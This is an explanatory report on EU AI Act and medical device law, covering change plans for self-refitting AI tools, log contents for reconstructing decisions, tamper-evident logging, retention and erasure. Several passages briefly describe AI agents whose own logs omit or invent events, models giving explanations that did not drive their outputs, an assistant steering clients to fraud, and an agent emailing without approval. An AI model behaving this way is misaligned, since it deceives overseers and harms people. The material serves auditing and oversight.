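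Once the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, the supplier of a new tool will have to comply with both laws. It will need only one set of technical documentation, and it may add the tests and reports that the AI Act requires to its existing procedures. MDCG strongly encourages makers to do this. The single file still has to meet all the requirements of both laws, and these differ in several ways:

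| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and works in patients | Tests against measures and thresholds that the provider set beforehand |
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended use | Also checks of the training, validation and test data for bias |
| Risk | Mainly health and safety | Also fundamental rights |
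| Traceability | Device identifiers, registration and tracking through the supply chain | Automatic logs of how the system functions |
| Monitoring | Performance, incidents and corrective action | Also, where relevant, interaction with other AI systems |

The row on traceability matters most for the March complaint. MDCG distinguishes tracing a device's movement and life cycle from tracing how it functions. An investigator could use the identifier to establish which product the hospital was using and who made it, but would need the log to find out what score the tool gave a patient.

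The last row covers linked systems, such as a ward alarm that relies on another supplier's risk classes. The AI Act requires the alarm's supplier to monitor such interactions where relevant. MDCG regards this as the main change to existing monitoring duties.

A hospital that builds its own warning tool doesn't need a notified body if it meets the conditions for in-house devices. MDCG concludes that the tool is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act wouldn't require the hospital to keep logs, although a mistake by its tool could harm a patient as badly as a mistake by a commercial one. MDCG recognises this risk and has promised further guidance on in-house devices.

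### Planned changes to a certified device

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that a provider determined in advance aren't substantial modifications. In MDCG's view, such changes also don't count as changes to the certified device under the Medical Device Regulation, so the notified body doesn't have to approve each one. The maker should include the planned changes in its change procedure and technical documentation. It should also describe the device's expected initial performance and how it will validate and manage later changes.

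This would make a nightly refit workable, but the legal basis is weak. Article 43(4) doesn't amend the device regulation's approval rule, which has no exception for planned changes. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds the requirements for devices that keep learning unclear under both laws. MDCG's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

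The best argument for MDCG's reading is that once a notified body has examined a plan, it has already considered the changes the plan allows. This is convincing if the body has checked the limits on the coefficients and the test each version must pass, but much less so if the plan is vague, or if the body sampled another product and never read the plan.

MDCG leaves open whether substantial modifications under the AI Act will match the changes that need a new assessment under device law until it sees the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. For now, the supplier has to ask whether a refit affects compliance with the AI Act, whether it could affect safety or performance, and whether it changes the original performance enough to require a new identifier. The answers may differ, so the change record has to show which test the supplier applied.

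More specific guidance may come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. In June 2025 it was working on guidance on PCCPs for AI devices, and MDCG expected this to become the basis for EU guidance.

### Limiting duties that overlap

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a way to reduce duplication between the Act and the medical device regulations. Under the new Article 2(13), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the Commission may limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the device regulations.

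A limit on an AI Act duty is lawful only if the product law provides at least as much protection as that duty and the Act's overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by law. These acts must specify which systems and duties each limit covers, its conditions, and how far it goes. Makers of medical devices would then have a year to prepare before their duties begin.

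The Commission could limit the duty in Article 12 to build a system that can keep logs, as well as the provider's duties to keep logs and give authorities access to them. But Article 2(13) doesn't cover the deployer's duty to keep logs, which is in Article 26. If the Commission removed only the Article 12 duty, the hospital would still have to keep any logs under its control, but the supplier might have built a tool that produced none.

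The Commission would find it hard to justify removing the logging duty, because device law doesn't seem to contain an equivalent. Several existing duties produce related records, but each leaves a gap:

- **Technical documentation** describes how the tool works in general.
- **Post-market surveillance** requires data on performance, but the maker can collect these through studies, complaints and monthly totals.
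- **Incident reports** depend on someone noticing a problem, and a score of 0.68 that triggers no alert is easy to overlook.
- **Device identifiers** can show the version in use, but they contain no scores or readings.

MDCG also treats record-keeping as an addition to existing device law, listing it among the AI Act requirements that makers have to build into their quality management systems. Article 2(13) compares legal requirements, so what makers do voluntarily shouldn't count, even if many hospital monitors already store an alarm history.

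Quality management, risk management and general documentation are better candidates for limits, because both laws already have detailed rules on them. The Commission could also partly limit the logging duty, for example by letting a maker use one system to collect both logs and surveillance data, as long as the system recorded events automatically.

### The proposed revision of the device regulations

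A separate proposal could remove most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would amend the regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, and move both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Its main aims are to simplify the rules, reduce administrative work for makers, and make certification more predictable and cost-efficient.

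The Commission proposed the move because it believes that applying both sets of rules in parallel "could lead to overlaps of requirements and stifle innovation". This reason appears in recital 23 of the proposal, which the association of European doctors reproduces in its suggested amendments (CPME, 2026).

Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, among them the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The duties on logging, technical documentation, planned changes and post-market monitoring do not apply. Article 2(13) would also stop covering medical devices, since it concerns only Section A. The proposal would let the Commission set AI requirements within device law, so the Commission could restore the logging duty by writing a new rule. Until that rule applied, the supplier of the warning tool would have no specific duty to log anything automatically.

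Parliament already proposed this move to Section B during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, but the deal of 7 May 2026 left devices in Section A, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The industry group MedTech Europe wrote afterwards that the Council's preference for parallel rules had prevailed, and called the revision of the device regulations "the critical vehicle" for addressing its remaining concerns.

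The member states may be less united than that result suggests. In June, several national delegations supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on the negotiations. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for devices. Several delegations also worried about the combined effect of the simplifications, which would make audits by notified bodies more flexible and change what makers have to report. If audits became less frequent, outsiders would have fewer chances to read the change records of a tool that keeps learning.

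Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in Pharmazeutische Zeitung. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, criticised the committee, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the objection is reasonable as long as there are no replacement rules on logging.

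Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). It would then have to agree on a final text with the Council, which had not reached a common position by June. It is unclear whether that text will provide for PCCPs, as the Council's progress report doesn't mention them.

### Britain, Canada and Japan

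In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, jointly published five principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) covering devices that use machine learning. A plan should be focused and bounded, reflect the device's risks, rest on evidence, be transparent and take account of the device's whole life cycle. The principles aren't binding, but a plan that let a supplier update any component whenever it chose would conflict with them.

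Canada has put the principles into practice through guidance that Health Canada finalised in February 2025. Makers of devices in the country's two highest risk classes normally need an amended licence before they make a significant change. Under the guidance, a maker can submit a PCCP for a machine-learning device and, once Health Canada has authorised it, make the planned changes without applying for an amendment each time. The plan has much the same parts as an American one.

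Britain had no comparable procedure in force when it signed the principles. Its device regulations date from 2002 and implement the EU's older directives. A year before signing, the MHRA had announced that it would develop rules for AI devices that change, including rules on PCCPs.

Japan let makers have a plan for future changes confirmed in advance earlier than any of them. It did so through a 2019 amendment to its law on medicines and devices, in force since September 2020. The maker then notifies the authorities before making a planned change and doesn't need a new approval.

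None of these rules seems to ban learning during use outright, but they accommodate it to different degrees:

| Rules | Advance approval of changes | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the first conformity assessment | Expressly allowed if the provider described and assessed the changes |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No express procedure | Not addressed; MDCG accepts changes planned under the AI Act |
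| United States | Yes, by statute | Possible; the FDA will consider plans for automatic changes |
| Canada | Yes, through guidance | Possible in principle, within the limits of an authorised plan |
| Britain | None in force in 2023 | No specific rule in the 2002 regulations |
| Japan | Yes, by statute | Possible in principle, but difficult if every update needs prior notice |

The Japanese procedure would suit a supplier that releases a tested version every three months and sends four notices a year. If every nightly refit counted as a separate change, the supplier of the hospital's tool would have to send 365 notices a year, each before the software had calculated the new coefficients.

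## What a record must contain to reconstruct a past decision

To explain why one patient scored 0.68 on 3 March, the hospital needs records made at the time, because advance approval of a refitting plan only determines whether the supplier may change its tool. How much the records must contain depends on what the hospital wants to find out.

### Four questions about a past decision

The AI Act requires traceability without defining it, and the word can refer to the ability to answer any of four questions:

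| Question | In the hospital case | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system put out? | A score of 0.68 and no alert | A log of the input, the score and the time |
| Which system state produced it? | The coefficients, threshold and other settings in force that evening | An identifier in the log and a stored copy of the state |
| Does replay give the same result? | Whether the same readings give 0.68 again | The exact input, the restored state and the same software |
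| What caused the result? | Whether a faulty refit, a missing reading or the patient's actual condition kept the score below 0.70 | Several runs, each with one thing changed |

A basic log with the patient's readings, the score and the time can be used to answer only the first question. Replay means running the old input through the restored system state to see whether it gives the recorded output, so someone must first find the March version.

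Even a successful replay doesn't show that a decision was sound. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, notes that many logging systems keep enough data to reproduce an output but too little to judge whether the model suited its purpose or had the right data. In one example from the paper, a payment scores 0.72 for fraud risk, just below the 0.75 threshold for staff review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The bank could not learn from replaying the score whether the model had underestimated the risk or whether the threshold was too high for payments of that type.

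Solozobov proposes a decision record with six parts: the context, the logic applied, the links to other systems, quality indicators, any human override, and the timing. The paper rates different kinds of system by how many of these parts they can supply without extra equipment. Systems with fixed rules supply five. Ordinary machine-learning models supply only the logic, which is available because their developers keep the trained weights under version numbers. Solozobov excludes systems that learn during use from the rating because the logic they applied on a given day is harder to recover.

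### A fuller log entry

The next table shows an entry that would let an investigator start on all four questions. The details are invented, like the case.

| Field | Entry for 3 March | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case | Entry 88,213, 21:40, patient 4471 | Locates the event in the sequence |
| Input | Heart rate 112, blood pressure 98/60 and the other readings, each with the time of measurement | Supplies the exact input for replay |
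| Retrieved data | Risk class "standard", from version 5.2 of the surgical risk system, read at 21:39 | Preserves data that may since have changed |
| State identifier | Refit of 3 March, 02:00, with a hash of the 30 coefficients | Points to the stored copy of the state |
| Settings | Alert threshold 0.70; last known value used for a missing reading | Shows how the tool prepared the readings and used the score |
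| Calibration in force | Of 100 past patients whom this version scores between 0.65 and 0.70, 68 deteriorated | Lets a reader interpret the score as a risk |
| Randomness | None | For a language model, shows which random numbers it used |
| Software and hardware | Scoring program 4.1, its libraries and the processor type | Helps explain a replay that gives a different result |
| Output | 0.68, no alert | Records the result |
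| Human action | A nurse's account opened the patient's screen at 21:52 and entered nothing | Shows what staff did with the result |

A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anything in the file changes. It is a safer identifier than a version number, which a supplier might leave unchanged for years. The name of the refit lets a reader find the change record, which should identify the training data. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to Article 12, likewise recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that generates a model.

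The calibration field, which is easy to overlook, shows how closely the model's scores match actual risk. A threshold of 0.70 means "alert at a 70% risk" only if about 70 of every 100 patients with that score deteriorate. The calibration figures must come from scoring past patients with the version in force on 3 March, and they must include the number of patients. If 68 of 100 patients deteriorated, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the hospital could not have told that evening whether the true risk was 68% or 74%.

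Solozobov points out that a decision record preserves what the system received, which may differ from what it should have received. If a loose sensor had left the tool with a heart rate from two hours earlier, the entry would contain a normal-looking number and replay would reproduce the 0.68. Recording the time of each measurement would reveal the problem.

The entry on human action also needs care, because it may not show what the person reviewed or approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. On 6 March the agent sends an attachment to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a permission beforehand that names the recipient and the file, but the server that issues these permissions has no record of one. The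 agent's log shows a click under a user's account, but the email still broke the policy. In the hospital, the 21:52 entry shows that someone opened a screen under the nurse's account. It doesn't show whether the screen displayed the 0.68 or whether the nurse noticed it.

### Storing the system state

The hash of the coefficients identifies a state but can't restore it, so someone has to keep the state itself. The simplest method is to save a full copy after every update. Nightly copies of a 200 MB model come to 73 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so a year of nightly copies comes to about 51 TB. If its maker released a version every five hours, as Cursor can with its coding model, the yearly total would be about 245 TB.

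The supplier can instead save a starting state and then only what each update changes. If each nightly update to the large model changes 1% of its parameters, the supplier has to store 700 million new values at two bytes each, plus about five bytes per value to record which parameter it belongs to, or 4.9 GB a night.

| Method for the 70-billion-parameter model | Storage for one year | Restoring the state of 3 March |
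|---|---|---|
| Full copy every night | 51 TB | Load one copy |
| Copy on 1 January plus every update | 1.9 TB | Load the copy and apply 61 updates |
| Copy on the first of each month plus every update | 3.5 TB | Load the March copy and apply two updates |

If one update is missing from the series, nobody can reliably restore any state between it and the next full copy, so the monthly copies are worth their extra 1.6 TB. The second method saves no storage if every update changes all 70 billion parameters, because each update is then as large as a full copy.

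Databases suit the method better because most of their contents stay the same from day to day. The operator of a face recognition system could keep one copy of its database and a list of every face added or removed, with the time of each change. Together, these would show whose faces the system searched on a given day.

In the hospital's case, 30 coefficients a night take up so little space that full copies are the obvious choice. Repeating the refit from saved training data is more useful as a check on the stored coefficients than as a substitute for them. Staff correct patient records for months afterward, so the supplier would have to keep the data exactly as they stood at 02:00 on 3 March.

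### Why replay can fail

With the original coefficients and readings, the hospital's tool should give 0.68 again, since its formula has no random element. If it gives 0.71, the difference most likely comes from a step before the formula. A newer program might average the heart rate over ten minutes instead of five, or treat a missing reading differently. The entries on settings and software would help an investigator find the difference.

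Language models are much harder to replay. They often choose each token partly at random, but their makers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token. Mahale cites a 2025 experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and still got 80 different answers. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token.

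The variation came from the server, which processes requests from several users in one batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. When the team used software that calculates the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Even with that software, a different graphics processor or software version can change the result.

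An investigator should replay a decision several times with nothing changed before testing possible causes. If the answers vary, Mahale's rule is to disregard any effect smaller than that variation. A single replay that doesn't match the log is weak evidence that someone altered the log, unless the record also shows that the replay used the same software and hardware as the original decision.

### Tampered and missing entries

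A supplier facing a complaint might have reason to change its log, and a hash chain makes such changes detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes 0.68 to 0.48 in entry 88,213, the stored hash no longer matches the entry. Recalculating that hash causes a mismatch at entry 88,214, and so on to the end of the log. A checking program goes through the chain and reports the first mismatch.

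The protection is weaker if the same company runs the log and the checking program. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, someone with full control can rewrite the log from any point and recalculate every later hash. They can also cut off the end. If they delete the last 2,000 of 90,000 entries, the remaining 88,000 still form a valid chain. The remedy is to regularly give someone outside the company the latest hash and the number of entries. A hospital that received both every night could detect the rewriting or deletion of any entry made before the last update it received.

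A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the hospital's tool crashed for ten minutes and scored nobody, its chain would still be intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do.

Detecting missing entries requires a second record that the system doesn't write. In *Hearsay* (2026), a separate process logs every request that an agent's software sends to the model and every reply. A program then compares the two records. Anything only in the outside record was omitted by the agent's software, and anything only in the agent's own record was invented or rewritten. The comparison has to be automatic, because people who received the outside record answered questions about the agent's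 run no better than before. Much of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. The record proved that the agent had produced those words, but not that they were true.

The hospital could do something similar with its bedside monitors. If 20 monitors each send readings every five minutes, the monitoring network should register 5,760 transmissions a day. If the tool's log has 5,750 scores, ten are missing, and the network's transmission times show which patients they belong to. The method fails where both records have the same gap, for example because a monitor was switched off. If the network's log for that evening is lost, nobody can tell whether the tool missed anything. Under Zhao's scheme, the auditor should then judge the claim of completeness "undecidable" and name the missing record.

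### Finding what caused a result

In the hospital's case, an investigator can look for causes by changing one thing at a time. If the 2 March version gives the same patient 0.73, the refit in the early hours of 3 March is why the patient got no alert. Repeating that refit without a suspicious batch of records might bring the score back to 0.73, which would suggest that the batch caused the change. These tests require the 2 March coefficients and the training data, in addition to the full log entry for 3 March.

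AI agents are harder to test, because changing one step can change the decisions made in later steps. Mahale shows the problem with an artificial chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third are idle steps, coin tosses that affect nothing. The second is the decisive step, a document retrieval that is also a coin toss. The fourth is an executing step, which copies the retrieval's value with a probability of 90% and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the values from the retrieval and the executing step.

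In the run under investigation, the retrieval gave 1, the executing step copied it and the outcome was 1. To measure a step's effect, an investigator repeats that step many times, lets the later steps respond, and subtracts the actual outcome from the average new one. The result depends on what happens to chance in the later steps:

| Step | Effect with new random numbers later | Effect with the original random numbers later |
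|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Executing step | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Repeating the first idle step with new random numbers also repeats the retrieval's coin toss, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5 even though the idle step did nothing. Repeating the retrieval itself has the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no amount of extra data could distinguish the idle step from the decisive one.

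Reusing the original random numbers solves that problem. The retrieval now keeps its value when the investigator repeats the idle step, so the idle step's effect is zero. But on about one run in ten, the executing step's random number makes it reverse the retrieval, giving 0 when the retrieval gives 1 and 1 when it gives 0. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and the retrieval's measured effect is exactly zero because its two influences cancel out.

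Holding the executing step at its recorded value reveals the retrieval's direct influence, which has a size of 0.25. An effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing. The two influences cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, which Mahale chose deliberately as the worst case for the method. In a real system, an investigator with one run to examine would not know how the weights compare.

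Two reasonable methods can also identify different steps as the cause. Mahale compared a measure that picks the step with the largest effect under the original random numbers with an existing rule that picks the last step with a clear effect. On 60 runs, the rule always picked the executing step, while the measure picked the retrieval step 52 times. The rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the measure finds the step whose own action made the difference. If a bank's agent retrieved the wrong customer's file and then refused a loan, the refusal settled the outcome but the retrieval was the mistake. A report on the cause has to state which of the two it identifies.

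### What the record must hold to test causes

Mahale turns these results into a list of requirements for agents' records. The most important are:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each step used;
- every input and output, or a hash with the content kept elsewhere;
- a key from which an investigator can regenerate the random numbers of each step;
- the probabilities from which a model chose its output;
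- the model, software and hardware versions;
- the outside data that a tool read, and when it read them;
- whether repeating a tool's action would have real effects, such as sending a payment twice.

The random keys add almost no overhead, but developers must include them from the start because nobody can add them afterward. Each key must depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If it depended on how many random numbers the system had already used, one extra step in a test run would change every later random number. The investigator would then be left with the measure that can't be used to distinguish a step that had no effect from one that determined the decision.

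Storing the probabilities is the most demanding requirement. A language model in effect gives each possible token a slice of the range from 0 to 1, and a random number picks the slice. A small change in the probabilities moves the slice boundaries, so the same random number can pick a different token. Mahale tested pairs of probability distributions that differed by 18%. The best matching method picked the same token 82% of the time, but it needs the original probabilities. Reusing only the random number picked the same token 63% of the time in the best case and 0.4% in the worst, which involved a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Without the stored probabilities, an investigator can still look for causes, but with much less precision.

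Mahale has not shown that such records work in practice. The paper describes a detailed plan to test whether the records companies already keep would lead an investigator to the steps that determined a decision. The experiment would compare the steps' measured effects with rankings based on how long each step took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action. Mahale had no access to a live regulated system and did not run the experiment. The paper's results come from artificial chains and probability distributions, and no provider has tried to meet the requirements.

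Most of the list is unnecessary for the hospital's tool, because a regression has no random choices to repeat and 30 coefficients are easy to compare from one night to the next. Requiring the full list for every high-risk system would burden simple tools with requirements meant for complicated ones.

### From a complete log to a legal finding

Even an intact and detailed log may not contain what a court or authority needs to establish. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can settle a yes-or-no question of fact only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses and contains the relation on which the answer depends.

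In one of Janssen's examples, a company has two agents. One may read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. The log shows that the first read the documents, the second sent a message, and both had permission. The company broke the law only if information from the documents reached the message, and a list of separate actions can't show that. The record would have to mark the documents as confidential and show what the message was based on.

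The hospital might have to determine whether a nurse could have intervened on 3 March. The log shows a score of 0.68 at 21:40 and no alert. The answer depends on facts that are not in the score, the coefficients or the hash chain: whether staff could see scores below the threshold, whether the nurse had authority to call a doctor, and whether there was still time to help.

Janssen's argument is sound but close to true by definition, since no one can use a record to answer a question about something it leaves out. The argument also doesn't show that the log itself has to contain everything, because an investigator could learn about the nurse's authority from the hospital's rules and the staff rota. Janssen accepts that Article 12 does not require logs to use legal categories, and relies more on Article 14, the Act's duty of human oversight. Janssen reports no results but plans a test in which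 three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from a plain log, from a log that traces where information came from, and from one that also has legal categories.

The criterion also does not cover a system's general behaviour, such as its fairness and robustness. To find out whether the March version underrated patients like the one who complained, for example, the hospital needs test results and calibration figures for many patients, even if it has documented that patient's case thoroughly.

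### Evidence spread across agents and companies

An investigator may also find that no single record covers the decision. Solozobov describes systems in which one agent divides a task among others, which may pass parts of it on. A recruiting agent might have one agent summarise CVs, another check references and a third rank the applicants. Each agent keeps its own log in its own format, often without a shared number linking the entries to one applicant. The instructions that explain why an agent took a step may disappear when the agent finishes the task.

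Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits on its authority, the reasons for its choices and what it passed on, with identifiers linking each task to its parts. The reasons a language model gives for its choices need outside support, because the model may produce a plausible explanation that had no influence on the result. A record that the software checked a specific rule before acting is better evidence. The proposal also depends on every company involved cooperating. For example, a recruiter that rents a model over the internet can't make the vendor record how the model reached its answer. Solozobov derives all this by analysis and has not built such a system.

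Outside investigators may also find that the vendor has changed the model before they arrive. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the vendor has the model, and a regulator has only the assistant's answers and a reported version name. The regulator later learns that the vendor has updated the model. It can test the new version but can't tell whether the fraud came from the old one.

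The paper ranks evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of a processor's memory may last less than one request, and the full text given to a model is lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Logs and document stores last longer but can change. Weights and training data last longest, but usually the vendor holds them and the people who first notice the harm can't access them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a system's behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved data and operating conditions that produced it. The state identifier in the hospital's log would be a modest form of attestation if someone other than the supplier held a copy of each night's hash. An investigator could then confirm in November that the coefficients the supplier handed over were those of 3 March. But attestation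 would not preserve the coefficients. If the supplier had overwritten them, the investigator could use the hash only to establish that the version handed over was a different one.

### Altering a system after an incident

The EU AI Act has one rule that protects this kind of evidence. Article 73(6) restricts alterations to the system after a serious incident until the provider has told the authorities about them. Read literally, it covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it does not cover a nightly refit.

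The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would more broadly require notice of any change that could negatively affect the assessment. The factors it lists include software updates to components involved in the incident, overwritten training data, and changes to log files or decision-making algorithms that make it harder to reconstruct the events. A refit that replaces the only copy of the coefficients fits that description well. According to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the consultation on the draft ended on 7 November 2025. No final version seems to have appeared.

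Suppose a recruitment tool refits itself every night and starts rejecting women, which the draft treats as a reportable infringement of fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident to report it, and paragraph 6 applies only after it reports. The tool could therefore refit itself 15 times before the restriction began. The provider would then have three ways to comply with the draft's reading.

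The provider could stop the refits, which preserves the tool's current state but leaves a discriminatory tool in use unless the employer stops using it. It could tell the authorities that the tool will keep refitting, but the Act doesn't settle whether one notice can cover a series of future changes, and a notice alone would not preserve the evidence. The provider could also copy the coefficients, training data, settings and logs before the next refit. If the copy is complete, later refits no longer affect the evaluation of the causes, so there is a good argument that they fall outside the restriction.

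Copying the system's state is the best solution for a system that alters itself, but a provider can copy only states that still exist. The version that started a pattern of rejections may be months old by the time anyone notices the pattern. A provider that routinely stores every state has little to do after an incident. If a provider keeps only the latest version, it may already have lost what investigators need, without having broken paragraph 6.

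The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the model, serial number, software version and firmware version, but none for the last refit, the system state or the place where the provider keeps a copy. A careful provider could put these in the general description of the incident, but a provider that left them out could truthfully enter the same software version for March and November, even if the system had changed in between.

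For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights, and the draft would count only significant, large-scale ones. The missed alert of 3 March would hardly qualify, even if the patient had died. The supplier would have to report it under the Medical Device Regulation. Article 73(6) applies after a report under the AI Act, so it would probably not protect the coefficients.

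## How long records are kept, and what must be erased

A complete record of 3 March can't help the patient in November if the supplier has lawfully deleted it by then. The AI Act sets a short minimum period for keeping logs and a long one for technical documentation. Data protection law often calls for earlier deletion, while the EU's new product liability rules give makers a reason to keep more records.

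### Six months and ten years

Suppose the supplier first sells the warning tool in September 2028, so the Act applies, and the missed alert happens on 3 March 2029. The supplier and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 18, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the supplier must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Mahale points out that the description of a system can therefore be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did.

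| Record | Minimum period under the Act | Earliest deletion | Still there in November 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry with the score of 0.68 | Six months | 3 September 2029 | Not necessarily |
| Log entry for the refit of 3 March | Six months | 3 September 2029 | Not necessarily |
| Technical documentation | Ten years from the sale | September 2038 | Yes |
| Coefficients in force on 3 March | None | 4 March 2029, at the next refit | Not necessarily |

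If everyone kept only the minimum, the hospital could find out in November why alerts start at 0.70, but not how close this patient came to triggering one.

How long a supplier must keep a record of a change depends on where the supplier files it. If the refit of 3 March appears only in the log, the supplier may delete the entry in September. If the supplier also lists the refit among the relevant changes in the technical documentation, it must keep the entry until 2038. This ten-year period runs from the sale, not from the change, so the supplier could discard an entry from August 2037 about a year later. The Medical Device Regulation is stricter because its ten years run from the sale of the last device that the declaration of conformity covers.

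Article 18 also requires member states to set rules for keeping the documentation available if a provider goes bankrupt, but the Act has no such requirement for logs.

### What "appropriate to the intended purpose" adds

Logs must be kept for at least six months. Both logging provisions also require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which may be longer, but the Act gives no method for working out that period.

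Keeping records for only six months is hard to justify for a tool meant to prevent serious harm, even though the supplier could argue that a score guides a patient's care for just a few hours. A family may need months to learn that a warning tool was involved. If hospitals found that most complaints about missed deterioration arrived within 18 months, a supplier would struggle to defend keeping records for only six. The draft European logging standard's rule on irreversible harm also supports a longer period.

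Even if an authority agreed with the patient, the March log would still be gone. The hospital would do better to agree on a retention period in its contract with the supplier, and to stop routine deletion as soon as it hears of a possible complaint.

### Data protection law and the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the tool's log because the entries relate to identifiable patients. Replacing names with patient numbers reduces the risk to patients, but the entries remain personal data as long as someone can link the numbers to people. The AI Act doesn't change the GDPR, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only if other law, particularly data protection law, doesn't provide otherwise.

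The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows the hospital to record only the personal data it needs. The log should include the patient's heart rate, which is needed to check the score, but not the patient's home address. The storage limitation principle allows the hospital to keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The chance that someone might find the data useful is not a sufficient purpose. A retention period based on when complaints usually arrive is much easier to defend.

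Patients can also ask the hospital to erase their data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, the hospital could refuse to delete the March entry before September. Lawmakers have postponed that duty, which is one of the best legal grounds for keeping logs, so until it applies the hospital would have to rely on medical records law or a foreseeable claim.

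The GDPR can also help a patient preserve evidence. Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which would include the 0.68 if it were still in the log. Under Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs. A patient who wrote to the hospital in August could save the March entry, but by November it might already have been deleted.

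In practice, one retention schedule can serve both the GDPR and the EU AI Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) treats the GDPR as a practical reference for checking record-keeping under the Act, because organisations already have procedures for it.

### Deletion under the AI Act itself

Some provisions of the AI Act require deletion. Under Article 4a, which the 2026 European Union regulation added, a provider may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

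Suppose the provider of a hiring tool tests it on 1,000 suitable applicants. The tool wrongly rejects 30 of 200 in one ethnic group (15%) and 64 of 800 in the other (8%). The provider corrects the tool and deletes the ethnicity data. If someone later claims that the uncorrected version discriminated, nobody can repeat the test on the same people. The provider can still keep the four totals, the method and the version number, but it has to write them down before it deletes the data. Article 4a also requires it to record why it needed the ethnicity data.

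A similar rule applies when police use a system to identify a suspect from recorded images. They must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The police file must still record that the search took place, so an investigator could later establish that police used the system, but perhaps not whose face it matched.

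### Removing a person from a trained model

The right to erasure is harder to apply to data that a system has already learned from. Suppose a former patient successfully objects to the use of their data in the nightly refits. The supplier removes the patient's record from the training data, and the next refit calculates all 30 coefficients without it, so the new version is exactly what it would have been if the record had never been there.

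The coefficients of 3 March still reflect that record. But the right to erasure covers only personal data, and nobody could work out one patient's readings from 30 numbers fitted to several thousand patients. The supplier therefore has a good argument for keeping the old coefficients, which replay requires.

The training data of 3 March do contain the patient's record, so once it is erased, nobody can repeat that refit exactly. Suppose a crude version of the tool scores patients by the share of similar past patients who deteriorated. If 70 of 100 did, the score is 0.70 and an alert goes out. If the erased patient was one of the 70, repeating the calculation gives 69 of 99, or 0.697, and no alert. Someone who didn't know about the erasure could conclude that the original alert was a mistake.

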